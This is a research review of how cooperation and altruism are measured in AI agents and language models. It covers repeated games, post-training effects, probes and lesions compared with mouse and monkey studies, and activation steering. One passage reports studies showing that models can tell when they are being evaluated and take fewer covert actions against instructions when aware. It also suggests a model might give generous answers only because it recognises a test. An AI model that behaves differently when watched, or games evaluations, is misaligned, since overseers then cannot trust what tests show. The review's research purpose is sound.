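Past play can change a model's behaviour as much as the payoffs do. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models played four repeated games for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6 per cent when it could see 80.

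The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. An agent estimating its future returns would have reason to respond this way, unlike one with a fixed concern for its partner. The researchers had told every agent that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and to aim for long-term rewards, so a selfish agent had good reason to cooperate as long as it trusted its partner.

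A training experiment in the same study looks like evidence for general prosociality. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model, on reasoning from the public goods game that they had selected for attention to long-term consequences. They then tested it on three other games. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, where players do best together by not undercutting each other, it rose from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent.

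The training transferred impressively from one game to others with different rules, but Liu and colleagues had trained the model to look ahead, which makes an investing agent more cooperative without raising its w. The model may also have simply learned to cooperate, since 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in cooperation. A one-off dictator game would have distinguished looking ahead from real generosity, because it has no later rounds to plan for.

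### What post-training does to cooperation

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) compared three stages of training in seven families of small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: base models, versions fine-tuned on example answers, and versions trained further using preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds.

Post-training worsened the "memory curse", the drop in cooperation when models see a longer history of play. Showing models 40 past rounds instead of two reduced average cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after fine-tuning on examples, and 11 points after the last stage of training. With the longer history, the post-trained versions also cooperated less than the base models in all six games where the only choice was whether to cooperate.

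The gap was largest in a donation game, where each of three players could pay to benefit the other two. Base models donated about 54 per cent of the time, compared with around 14 per cent after fine-tuning and 10 per cent after the last stage. This drop is weak evidence that post-training removed a natural generosity, because the base models donated at almost the same rate whether a donation gave the others 2.4 times what it cost the donor or only 1.1 times. Their rate was close to one half and barely responded to the payoffs, as one would expect from a model choosing more or less at random.

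Liu and colleagues also separated giving from its future rewards. They showed the models scripted records of past play and told them either that this was the final round or that another was 99 per cent likely. Averaged over the three stages, the models donated 61.0 per cent of the time in the final round and 64.0 per cent when another round was likely. The prospect of a return therefore explains little of the donating in this test. The instruction did have an effect in a game about sharing a limited resource, where restraint rose from 43.9 per cent in the final round to 59.0 per cent when another was likely.

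A model that gives even when no future rounds remain may still be responding to earlier ones. In a final-round public goods game, fine-tuned models contributed about 16 points less when they could see records of earlier play than when they could not. The difference was 12 points for models from the last stage, though both figures varied widely between model families. Such a model has something like a conditional w, which falls when others have behaved badly.

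The effect of preference or reward training also depended on how the researchers measured cooperation. In a one-off public goods decision, versions from the last training stage contributed almost 9 percentage points more often than versions from the previous stage. In repeated play with a long history, they contributed slightly less. A developer who used only the one-off game would have concluded that the last stage made the models more generous.

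### Training a model on descriptions of people

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed what models believed about others and then tested how the models treated others. They generated sets of documents about how people use AI assistants, including news articles, research papers and forum threads, and matched the sets by task and setting. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit them in the antisocial set. Each set contained 12,358 training documents averaging about 900 words. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each set, and repeated the training three times.

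The experiment tests whether expecting the best or worst of people changes how a model treats them. The training did not directly teach the models to be prosocial or antisocial, because none of the documents included a reward for helping or an instruction to help.

In the trust game, a model had $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who was either a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent. Without information about the other player's past behaviour, the prosocial versions expected more back than the antisocial versions did from all three kinds of player. They also sent more to people and users of AI assistants, but the difference was smaller for AI agents. The researchers then supplied records of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had been generous or exploitative. In some trials, a random device decided how much to return, but the other player still kept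 the rest.

| Counterpart and record | Original Qwen | After antisocial documents | After prosocial documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $7.3 | $8.6 |
| AI user, generous | $6.0 | $3.7 | $8.6 |
| Random device, generous | $5.1 | $9.0 | $8.9 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $0.1 | $4.3 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $7.2 | $5.4 |

The antisocial versions sent almost nothing to an exploitative person but $7.2 when a device had produced the same record. Both players' expected payoffs were the same in the two cases, so no single value of w can explain the difference. The cases differed in whether a person had chosen to keep the money. The models seem to have withheld money from people they identified as exploiters, much as people punish rule-breakers.

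Investors' choices are weak evidence about w in any case. The original Qwen predicted that it would get back about $11.3 if it sent an unfamiliar person all $10, yet it sent only $1.5. An investor interested only in its own average return would have sent everything, so selfishness cannot explain the low figure. Caution could explain it, or the model's forecasts may not have guided its choices.

Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator game in which they tripled the gift. The original model gave nothing, which suggests a w below 1/3 if the model understood the game. On average, the prosocial versions gave an AI user more than the antisocial versions did. But the antisocial versions did not give less than the original. They gave an unfamiliar person $3.0 on average, though this varied widely between training runs. Versions trained on a second antisocial set, which avoided describing how AI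 assistants behave, gave $9.4 of their $10, although they reported very little trust in people and scored high on a test of psychopathic traits.

That last group's high giving in the dictator game is more likely to reflect disruption from fine-tuning on thousands of documents, whatever their message, than extreme generosity. Training on documents about misaligned AI also raised giving, to $6.2. The fairest comparison is therefore between the prosocial and antisocial versions, which had similar amounts and kinds of training.

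The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from another developer. Its prosocial versions also sent more to an unfamiliar person than its antisocial versions, $3.4 compared with $1.1. In three other respects, the two models disagreed:

- Antisocial training lowered OLMo's transfers to an unfamiliar person below the original's $2.3, whereas it had raised Qwen's.
- The prosocial OLMo expected slightly less money back than the antisocial one ($12.6 compared with $13.2), so optimism about returns cannot explain why it sent more.
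- With an exploitative device, the prosocial OLMo sent more than the antisocial one ($6.5 compared with $3.5), the reverse of Qwen's result.

Antisocial training had more consistent effects in a simulated fishery, where five agents shared a lake and each tried to maximise its own long-term income. When one antisocial agent joined four agents running the original model, none of 15 groups made the fish last 12 months, with either Qwen or OLMo. Prosocial training did not make groups more sustainable than the originals. All five groups of the original Qwen lasted the full year, compared with six of 15 groups made up entirely of prosocial versions. Believing that other people mean well may make an agent more trusting without making it better at managing a shared resource.

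### From joint tasks to unrewarded help

Other researchers have trained models on the games themselves. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They rewarded some versions for the total payoff of both players and penalised others for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Some of the moral strategies the models learned carried over to other two-player games. However, these rewards directly encoded concern for the partner or a duty towards it, whereas the reward for an agent that learns to hold a gate for its partner includes neither.

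None of the studies in this section trains agents in tasks that force them to act together and then tests whether they help elsewhere without reward. The Mistral experiment started from a cooperative game, but tested the model where cooperation was still a good long-term strategy. *Social Priors* tested giving that could bring no return, but the models had learned from documents instead of from working with anyone. The closest equivalent is Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment with people, which found that long games in which cooperation benefited players made them more generous in one-off games afterwards. But players could have done well in the long games without needing each other in the way that the agents at the gate do.

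### Familiar games and imaginary money

A language model can reproduce an answer from its training data. The prisoner's dilemma in Affonso's illustration used neutral labels, "Option J" and "Option F", but kept the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A model that recognises these payoffs may defect because textbooks describe defection as the rational choice, or cooperate because textbooks report that people often do. Johnson and Obradovich found that text-davinci-003 divided money with humans much as people do in published experiments, with many offers of nothing and many of half. The model could have learned that pattern from reports of those experiments.

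Unfamiliar payoffs and a new story would make copying harder, but small changes to a prompt can have large effects. A later section describes models whose cooperation collapses when only the action labels change, and attempts to alter dictator-game giving by steering a model's internal activity. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of one game when it gave only its decision, but in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it had to explain itself first. An estimate of w from either version would not have predicted the model's choices in the other.

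The money is usually imaginary as well, so giving it away has no obvious effect on the giver. If a model values points only because it was prompted to maximise them, giving them away may mean that it misunderstood the instruction. Johnson and Obradovich's task without a recipient is a useful check of whether the model tries to keep the money when nobody else could have it. Testers could also have the model share resources it needs for an assigned job, such as time or computing power, so that giving them away makes the job harder.

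A further difficulty is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) showed that greater awareness of being evaluated can make models take fewer covert actions against their instructions. Neither study measured generosity, and both used models that newer ones have since replaced.

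A model in a dictator game gets nothing back from the recipient, but it may still give away half its money only because it recognises the game and has learned that developers favour generous answers. It might instead take the game for an economics exam and give the selfish answer. To reduce both effects, testers can hide the choice inside ordinary work, as in the simulated company, where agents could send colleagues information without giving anything up. They can then make helping require a small sacrifice and compare the result with the same choice presented openly as a dictator game. If the model gives away half its money in the game but will not spend a minute of its working time on a colleague, the game has measured how it answers questions about sharing.

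## Partner information inside agents trained to coordinate

A dictator game shows how much a model gives away, but not why. Researchers can also record the activity inside an artificial network and look for information about the partner. They find plenty in agents that have learned to coordinate, but the agents need most of it for their own reward. To find signs of concern for the partner, researchers have to look for something that a purely self-interested agent would have no use for.

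### How a linear probe works

When a network processes an observation, each of its internal units takes a numerical value. The list of these values at one moment is the hidden activity, h. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to recover some other quantity, y, from that list:

y = Wh + b,

where W contains a weight for each unit and b is a constant. Suppose y is the partner's distance from the gate and the network has only two units. If the weights are 4 and −1 and the constant is 3, activity of 0.5 and 2 gives an estimate of (4 × 0.5) − 2 + 3 = 3 steps.

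To find the weights, the researcher runs the trained agent for many episodes, records h and y together, and chooses the W and b that give the smallest errors. The researcher then tests the formula on new episodes. The agent's network stays the same throughout. If y is a category, such as which of three doors the partner will use, the probe calculates a score for each door and picks the highest.

A probe that works on new episodes shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. For example, an agent that observes the whole arena sees its partner's colour and position. A probe might recover the colour from the first layer even if colour never affected the agent's actions.

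One check is a control task, in which the researcher gives each situation an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does as well on these labels as on the real variable, it may be memorising examples. Another check is to fit the probe to an untrained network of the same design, because even random connections pass on much of their input. To find out whether the agent uses the information, the researcher needs to remove or scramble it with a lesion and compare the effect with that of an equally large lesion elsewhere in the network.

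### Where the partners are going

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018), an early study, probed three agents that moved around a flat space with three landmarks. The agents earned the most reward when each landmark had an agent close to it and none of them collided. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but had no direct information about where the others were heading.

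After training the agents for 100,000 episodes, the researchers recorded 4,000 more. They used a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps to predict, from one agent's hidden activity, which landmark another agent would end up covering. They fitted the probes on three quarters of the recorded episodes and tested them on the rest.

Probes on the first hidden layer correctly identified the other agents' goals 50 to 70 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent for guessing. They did better than chance even at the first time step. Probes on the raw observations and the second hidden layer were less accurate, and probes on the agent's actions did no better than chance. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to transform their observations in a way that made the others' goals more explicit.

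That conclusion needs a comparison with an untrained network, which they did not make. The first layer turns 14 numbers into 128, and even random connections could produce combinations that are easier for a linear formula to use. The failure to predict goals from actions is also weak evidence that the agents ignored their partners' goals. An agent's next move may depend on both its partner's goal and its own position, in which case a linear formula can't recover the goal from the move alone.

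The probes could also have succeeded just by learning the agents' habits. Under the standard training method, agents tended to return to particular landmarks. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the group covered all three, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by giving the same answer every time. For their main results, Matiisen and colleagues therefore used agents trained with a method that shuffled their order in every episode, so that they could not rely on fixed habits.

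They also replaced two of the three agents with simple programs that each always went to its own fixed landmark, leaving one free. The group covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when the free one was the third agent's favourite, but in only 5 or 2 per cent when it was one of the others. Agents trained with shuffling did about as well with these programs as with each other.

Adapting to a partner's destination thus made the agents better at the task. Because all three shared one reward, even a self-interested agent would benefit from learning to adapt. A probe for the partner's goal would work as well on such an agent as on one that cared about its partner.

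### Mice and agents that have to act together

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, gave mice a task much like the gate. Two thirsty mice stood on either side of a transparent divider with small holes. Each had a port to poke with its nose at one end and a water spout at the other. The mice got water only if both poked within a set time of each other. Over 30 daily sessions, the researchers shortened the time limit from 3 seconds to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

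By the end, 76 per cent of the pairs coordinated better than chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the timing of one mouse's pokes. The mice had learned to wait near the port for their partners. When an opaque divider blocked their view, they almost stopped waiting and coordinated less well.

The researchers recorded 12,798 neurons in 17 pairs of mice, all in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that contributes to social decisions, among other functions. The activity of some neurons followed the partner's distance from its port. With the opaque divider in place, the proportion of neurons that did this fell by 76 per cent, whereas the proportion that followed the mouse's own position fell by 23 per cent. Mice with more partner-related neurons tended to coordinate better, although this accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation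 in performance.

The partner's position also affected activity more just before a successful poke than while the mice were drinking, when neither depended on the other. One would expect this difference if the signal served the task. But it doesn't show that the mice were indifferent to each other, because even a mouse that cared about its partner would have little reason to track its position while both were drinking.

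Jiang and colleagues then silenced the region with a drug that acted on specially modified neurons. The mice poked about as often as before but coordinated less and spent less time waiting. In a separate test, they were still as interested in an unfamiliar mouse. The researchers also used light to silence the neurons for a single second. Doing this just before the mice poked reduced success, but doing it just afterwards had no effect on the next trial. Both methods affected the region's neurons in general, so the results do not show that silencing the partner-related neurons caused these effects.

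Three other observations are more relevant to concern for the partner, although the researchers made them for other reasons. First, they let one mouse in a pair drink freely before the session. It then poked far less, even though its partner could get no water unless it poked. This resembles the test of guaranteeing an agent's own reward to see whether it still helps. If the mouse understood the effect on its partner, it put little weight on the partner's thirst. But it may never have learned that its poke brought water to anyone else.

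In another condition, one mouse could get water by poking alone, while the other had to match the first mouse's timing. The first mouse could have helped by waiting and would have lost little, but the second mouse coordinated no better than chance. These mice had not practised the mutual version, so the first may not have known that waiting would help. Finally, the pairs that coordinated best were no more sociable than other pairs in their home cage, as measured by sniffing, grooming and huddling.

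The artificial version of the task had two agents in a small grid world with a barrier between them. Each agent had its own 256-unit recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. To earn a reward, the agents had to reach their ports within two time steps of each other and then collect their "water". The ports moved, so timing alone was not enough. For comparison, the researchers examined the same agents after an earlier training phase in which each could earn rewards independently.

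Like the mice, the agents learned to pause when their partner was still far from its port. Information about the partner explained more of their network activity after cooperative training than after independent training. This comparison is more informative than one with an untrained network, because both sets of agents had learned to find ports and water. Removing the partner's position from an agent's observations greatly reduced joint successes in the cooperative task but made no difference in the independent one.

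Each network also estimated the agent's future reward. After cooperative training, this estimate rose when the partner poked, but only if the agent was close enough to its own port to take advantage of it. When the agent was farther away, the poke affected the estimate no more than it did after independent training. Training requires any such estimate to reflect whether the partner's action could bring the agent a reward, so the estimate could look the same in an agent that was concerned for its partner.

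The lesions in these agents were more precise than those in the mice. Some units were most active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away, when it should hold back. Others were most active when both were close and it should proceed. Removing the "proceed" units reduced the number of pokes by 73 per cent. Removing the "hold" units left the number of pokes almost unchanged, but more of them failed to coincide with the partner's. Random lesions had little effect, even when matched for the amount of activity removed.

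The agents therefore used information about their partners. As at the gate, though, waiting for a partner also served their own reward.

### Partner information in a chase

Similar signals appear in agents with opposing goals. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, 2025) looked for activity that rose and fell together in two interacting individuals. They first recorded pairs of mice that were free to sniff, chase, fight or ignore each other.

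Their method starts with two tables of activity, X₁ and X₂, one for each mouse, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. After centring each column on its average, they calculated how every neuron in one brain varied with every neuron in the other, and broke the result into simpler parts:

X₁ᵀX₂ = W₁ΔW₂ᵀ.

Each column of W₁ is a weighted combination of the first mouse's neurons, and the matching column of W₂ is the combination in the second mouse that varies with it. The numbers in Δ measure how strongly each pair varies together. The researchers kept the pairs that varied together more strongly than in time-shuffled data and called them the shared subspace. They called the remaining activity in each brain its unique subspace.

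They recorded from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, another frontal region involved in social behaviour. The shared subspace accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in activity in neurons that inhibit others, compared with about 5 per cent in neurons that excite others. The shared subspace disappeared when a barrier separated the mice. It also contained information about things the partner was doing independently, so it did not arise only from the mice moving in step.

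Among the inhibitory neurons, the shared subspace was larger in pairs of mice that spent more time attacking, and the relationship was strong (R² = 0.68). This kind of synchrony is therefore not evidence of a bond between the mice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fighting requires each mouse to pay close attention to the other.

Their main artificial agents were also opponents. An explorer earned rewards for reaching new parts of a grid, and a chaser earned rewards for colliding with it. The two networks developed shared activity during training. The chaser's network contained more information about its opponent than the explorer's did, and chasers with more of this information had more collisions. When the researchers removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from a chaser's network, the chaser collided with the explorer less often and had it in view less of the time. Removing a similar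 amount of unrelated activity did not significantly reduce either.

The chaser passes two demanding tests for partner information. Researchers can read the other agent's behaviour from the chaser's network, and removing some of that network's activity changes the chaser's social behaviour. But the chaser uses this information to get in the explorer's way, so the same results in a cooperative agent would not show that it wished its partner well.

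Any coordination task gives agents a reason to learn their partner's position, timing and goal, so the task alone can explain why they represent these. Evidence of concern would be a variable for the partner's welfare that persists and continues to guide what the agent does when the agent's own reward no longer depends on that welfare. A self-interested agent could then discard the information, while a concerned one would still need it to decide when to help.

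### Monkeys that give each other juice

In the gate task, a researcher could not test for such a variable, because both agents always receive their points together. A probe for the partner's reward would succeed by detecting the agent's own reward. Neuroscientists who study monkeys have avoided this problem by varying the two rewards separately.

Chang, Gariépy and Platt (2012), in *Neuronal reference frames for social decisions in primate frontal cortex*, recorded neurons in three frontal regions while monkeys decided who would receive a reward. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, mainly responded to the deciding monkey's own rewards. Neurons in the groove of the anterior cingulate cortex responded when a reward went to the other monkey or to nobody, as if signalling a reward the deciding monkey had missed. On the adjoining ridge, some neurons responded to the other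 monkey's rewards, some to the deciding monkey's own and some to both.

Many of these neurons would have been impossible to tell apart without separate rewards. A neuron that signals a missed reward also becomes active when the partner is rewarded, so it could be mistaken for a sign of interest in the partner unless the researcher includes trials in which nobody is rewarded. The review *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports that, during social decisions, neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the brain, signalled the size of a reward but not who received it. A probe could therefore detect reward size there without finding anything specific to the partner.

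Even neurons that respond specifically to a partner's reward do not show whether the animal welcomes that reward, because it would need the same information to resent it. In an earlier experiment with this kind of task, monkeys preferred giving juice to a partner over giving it to nobody. But when they would get juice themselves either way, they preferred that the partner got none. The first preference implies a positive w and the second a negative one. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this pattern, since it would favour the opposite choice in both cases.

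Recordings also don't show whether a region is necessary for prosocial choices, as the commentary *Anterior cingulate cortex* points out. In *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences*, Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) investigated this with lesions. An actor monkey looked at a shape whose orientation indicated whether juice would go to itself, a familiar monkey or neither. The actor could accept that outcome by looking at a target or refuse it by looking away.

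The important comparison was between offers to the other monkey and offers to neither. The actor got no juice in either case, and refusing either offer led to a five-second blank screen. Accepting more of the offers to the other monkey therefore indicated that the actor preferred its partner to get juice. Before surgery, this preference disappeared when a measuring cylinder replaced the partner.

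After all six actors had learned the task, the researchers lesioned the anterior cingulate cortex in three and kept the other three as controls. They then tested all six with the old shape and, later, with a new one. For the old shape, the table gives the difference between the percentages of offers accepted for the other monkey and for neither.

| Group | Before surgery or rest | Afterwards, old shape | Afterwards, new shape |
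|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 11 points | 14 points | 2 of 3 monkeys preferred to give |
| Monkeys with lesions | 13 points | 6 points | None of 3 preferred to give |

The monkeys with lesions could no longer form a new preference for rewarding the partner, though they quickly learned which orientation of the new shape meant juice for themselves and accepted 97 per cent of those offers. Basile and colleagues suggest that their remaining preference for the old signal may have been a habit, a liking for the signal itself that no longer depended on seeing the partner drink. A test that used only familiar signals would have missed much of the damage.

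The lesions may have disrupted the monkeys' ability to connect the new signals with the right recipient, rather than the value they placed on giving. The monkeys' pupils are some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. After the monkeys accepted an offer with the new shape, all three still had wider pupils just before the outcome when nobody would get juice than when the partner would. Their brains evidently distinguished the two offers in some way, but the distinction no longer affected their choices. A probe on the system controlling their pupils might well have detected the partner's reward.

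The result is suggestive at best, because each group had only three monkeys and one of the controls also failed to form the new preference. Two of the monkeys with lesions also developed a slight but reliable tendency to give juice to the cylinder, which the researchers could not explain.

### A version for trained agents

The same separation would be easier to achieve in an artificial agent. The tester could add two panels at the gate, one showing how many points the agent will receive and the other how many its partner will. If both panels showed the same number throughout training, the agent might treat its partner's panel as a second display of its own reward. It would then seem to respond to its partner's welfare when it was responding to its own expected reward. To prevent this, the tester could first train the agent alone with panels that vary independently, so that it learns which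 one predicts its own points.

After the team training, the tester would stop all learning and begin with the probe. Each panel would show 0 or 4 points, in all four combinations. The tester would fit the probe to predict the partner's points, using only episodes in which the agent's own points were the same, and test it on new ones. The probe should do better on the trained network than on an untrained one or on an agent trained only to pass the gate alone. It should also still work when something other than the panel, such as a visible pile of food, shows what the partner will get. Otherwise, it may only have detected the panel's brightness.

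The tester would then need to give the agent a choice in which the partner's reward no longer affects the agent's. Suppose the agent's own points are safe and its partner is about to leave for good. Holding the gate takes 1 point from the agent and gives the partner either 4 points or none. An agent with w above 1/4 should hold the gate when the partner would get 4 points and let go when it would get none.

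Finally, the tester would lesion the signal. If u is the direction in the network's activity that the probe uses, scaled to a length of 1, the lesion replaces h with

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

This removes the activity along that direction and leaves the rest alone. The tester would compare helping and joint-task performance before and after.

| Helping after the lesion | Joint-task performance after the lesion | Likely explanation |
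|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Helping depends on the partner's reward, and coordination does not |
| Falls | Falls | The lesion also removed something both need, such as the partner's position |
| Stays the same | Falls | The signal was useful only for coordination |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The network does not use the signal, or has another copy of it |

Lesioning the agent's representation of its partner's position should have the reverse effect, disrupting the joint task but not the helping. This comparison is fair only if helping takes a simple action, such as pressing a button, that does not depend on where the partner is. The tester should also check that the agent still makes good choices about its own points, as Basile's monkeys did.

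The result in the first row of the table would be the best evidence of concern among the four, but it would not prove concern. A role-following agent told to help its teammate also has to know what the teammate stands to gain. An envious agent needs the same information, though removing it should make that agent less harmful rather than less helpful. The probe and lesion can identify what the agent's helping depends on, but the tester still needs the behavioural controls to work out why it helps.

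The method could also miss real effects of concern. The network might encode the partner's reward in a form that no linear formula can recover, or an agent might help so consistently that it doesn't need the information. Yoshida and Man's agent with coupling alone, for example, passed food without receiving any information about its partner's energy, so a probe would have found little to read.

Matiisen, Jiang and Zhang and their colleagues probed their artificial agents for positions, actions and goals, but did not run this experiment. The lesions in the two later studies affected performance in the task the agents had trained on. Another group may have tried something similar under a different name. Sanyal's lesions separated helping from the ability to act, but in a hand-built agent rather than a trained one. Steering experiments on language models change generosity by adding activity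 rather than removing a signal that the model learned for a partner's reward.

Jiang's agents would be a good starting point because their networks are small and the researchers already have a version trained without any need for a partner. But testers could not simply repeat the experiment with the mouse that was no longer thirsty, because the mouse could feel that it had drunk enough. A trained network with no input for its remaining rewards would keep poking after its water ran out. Its partner would still benefit, so the agent would look generous only because it could not detect that its own rewards had ended.

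## Altruism directions inside language models

Researchers have made language models more generous by changing their internal activity rather than the prompt. They find a pattern of activity that differs between generous and selfish answers, strengthen or weaken it, and record how much the model gives. These experiments show that the pattern can control giving, but it may not represent concern for the recipient. It could instead represent a rule about fair division or a habit of playing a generous character.

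### Finding a direction and pushing along it

For each token of text, a language model passes its hidden activity, the list of numbers h, through a series of layers. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) when the model gives generous answers and (1, 2) when it gives selfish ones. The difference, x = (2, −1), is the direction from selfish to generous. Steering adds a multiple of x while the model produces its answer:

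h′ = h + βx.

A positive β pushes the activity towards the generous average, and a negative β pushes it towards the selfish one. A related method, clamping, sets the activity along a direction to a fixed value, c:

h′ = h + (c − u·h)u,

where u is the direction scaled to a length of 1. With c at zero, this is the lesion described in the previous section.

A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers. Sparse autoencoders try to break the activity into simpler parts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes them as having an encoder, which detects features in the activity, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activity from them:

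h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is the direction of one feature, f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has far more features than h has numbers, but its training encourages it to use only a few at a time. Researchers can look at which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce.

Steering that changes a model's choices is stronger evidence than a successful probe, since a probe can read information that the network never uses. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, looked for a direction associated with leaving a task to help someone in need. In three small models, the direction distinguished empathic text from task-focused text almost perfectly, though the test set had only 15 pairs. In two of the models, adding or subtracting the direction had the intended effect in only 62 to 65 per cent of trials. In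 the third, adding it nearly always worked, but subtracting it produced blank or garbled text. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a wider gap between prediction and control. A probe could predict how settled an agent was on its next action, but no intervention tried at the same place in the network reliably controlled that action.

Changing a model's behavior by pushing its activations along a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. A strong push can put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so researchers need to compare its effect with that of equally strong pushes in random directions. The effect can also depend on context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that biased a model towards treating statements as factual at the start of a conversation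 and had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras.

### What controls giving in the dictator game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, divide $100 with another player. The model had to answer with a whole number, so they calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to the most likely answers. When the prompt called it "a decision maker", it gave away 46.4 per cent on average. Adding "generous" raised this to 49.1 per cent, while adding "selfish" lowered it to 22.1 per cent.

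The "selfish" prompt changed the gift by 24 percentage points, while the "generous" prompt changed it by less than 3. The contrast between the two prompts may therefore reflect how the model plays a selfish character more than why it normally gives.

Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that contributed to this contrast. They kept those that contributed in the same direction in eight other versions of the prompts, which used different sums of money or words such as "egoistic". These 2,048 features made up 0.024 per cent of the total and were most common in the middle layers.

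They then ran the generous prompt but replaced the activity of these features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. The average gift fell from 49.1 to 30.5 per cent, closing about 69 per cent of the gap between the two prompts. Patching uses values the network itself produced, so it is less likely than strong steering to create an unnatural state.

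The features that mattered most seem to concern how to divide money. Some made words such as "split" and "50" more likely, and others made "zero" more likely. Replacing features of this kind changed the gift substantially, but replacing features associated with words such as "sad" and "hate" made almost no difference. These results look more like a choice between rules of division than concern for the recipient, although a model could be concerned without using emotional words.

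Steering under the neutral prompt supports the same conclusion. Steering towards generosity concentrated the language model's answers on an equal split, and steering the other way moved them towards zero. A fairness rule explains the concentration at one half better than a larger w does, because the simple model with w predicts giving either nothing or everything.

### Does the direction carry over to other games?

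Zhang and colleagues added the same steering vector in four other settings: a dictator game in which the recipient got either a quarter of each gift or four times its value, an ultimatum game, a public goods game and a trust game. Positive steering generally made the model's choices more prosocial, and negative steering made them more selfish. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with positive steering and 2.8 per cent with negative steering.

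The vector therefore changes more than the answer to one familiar question. But an investor in the trust game may send more because it expects more back, so the dictator game with altered values is a better test of concern for the recipient. In the simple model, a player should give if w is above 1/4 when gifts are quadrupled, but only if w is above 4 when they shrink to a quarter. If steering raised w from 0.2 to 0.5, giving should increase greatly when gifts are quadrupled and stay the same when they shrink. If giving rose by similar amounts in both cases, the vector would be making the model more willing to give money away regardless of how much the recipient gained.

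The vector might also affect the model's choices about money when nobody else is involved. Zhang and colleagues used it in two tasks where the model divided $100, in one between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other between money today and a larger sum in a year. They describe the results as consistent with evidence that people's preferences about risk, time and other people are correlated. That description would make sense if the vector affected these choices too, in which case it is not specific to other people's welfare.

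To check that the vector didn't simply change numbers, the researchers tried it on three puzzles with whole-number answers. One was to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Steering barely changed the answers. But each puzzle has a single correct answer, which may make the model's response harder to shift than an open choice would be. A stricter test would have the model divide $100 between two accounts of its own. If the vector still changed the division, its effect could not come only from concern for someone else.

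### Sounding generous and giving more

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived the altruism direction from everyday moral dilemmas, so every game tested whether it transferred. They gave 50 dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues to Qwen2.5-7B and instructed it to respond either altruistically or selfishly. They then subtracted the model's average activity in the selfish responses from its average activity in the altruistic ones.

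Without steering, the model gave $15 of its $100 in the dictator game. With β at 3, it gave $55. This is strong steering, since it adds three times the average difference between the altruistic and selfish responses. At more extreme settings, the model's answers became less coherent, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Reducing generosity was harder. Negative steering made the model slightly more selfish down to a β of −2, but below that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. If the direction were a simple scale of concern, offers should have kept falling to zero. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions.

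The two models also differed in their default behavior. Qwen's ordinary responses resembled those it gave when told to be selfish, while Llama's ordinary gift was close to the one it made when told to be generous. Subtracting selfish from generous activity may therefore have isolated mainly an altruistic role in Qwen and mainly a selfish one in Llama.

Steering also changed how Qwen explained its choices. In the dictator game, "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response with β at −3 and almost never with β at 3, while "kind" went from never appearing to appearing about once per response. The explanations sometimes changed much more than the choices. In one game, Qwen had caused another agent to lose $100 and could decide how much to repay. As β rose from 0 to 5, another language model's ratings of Qwen's altruism tripled, but the repayment rose by only 50%.

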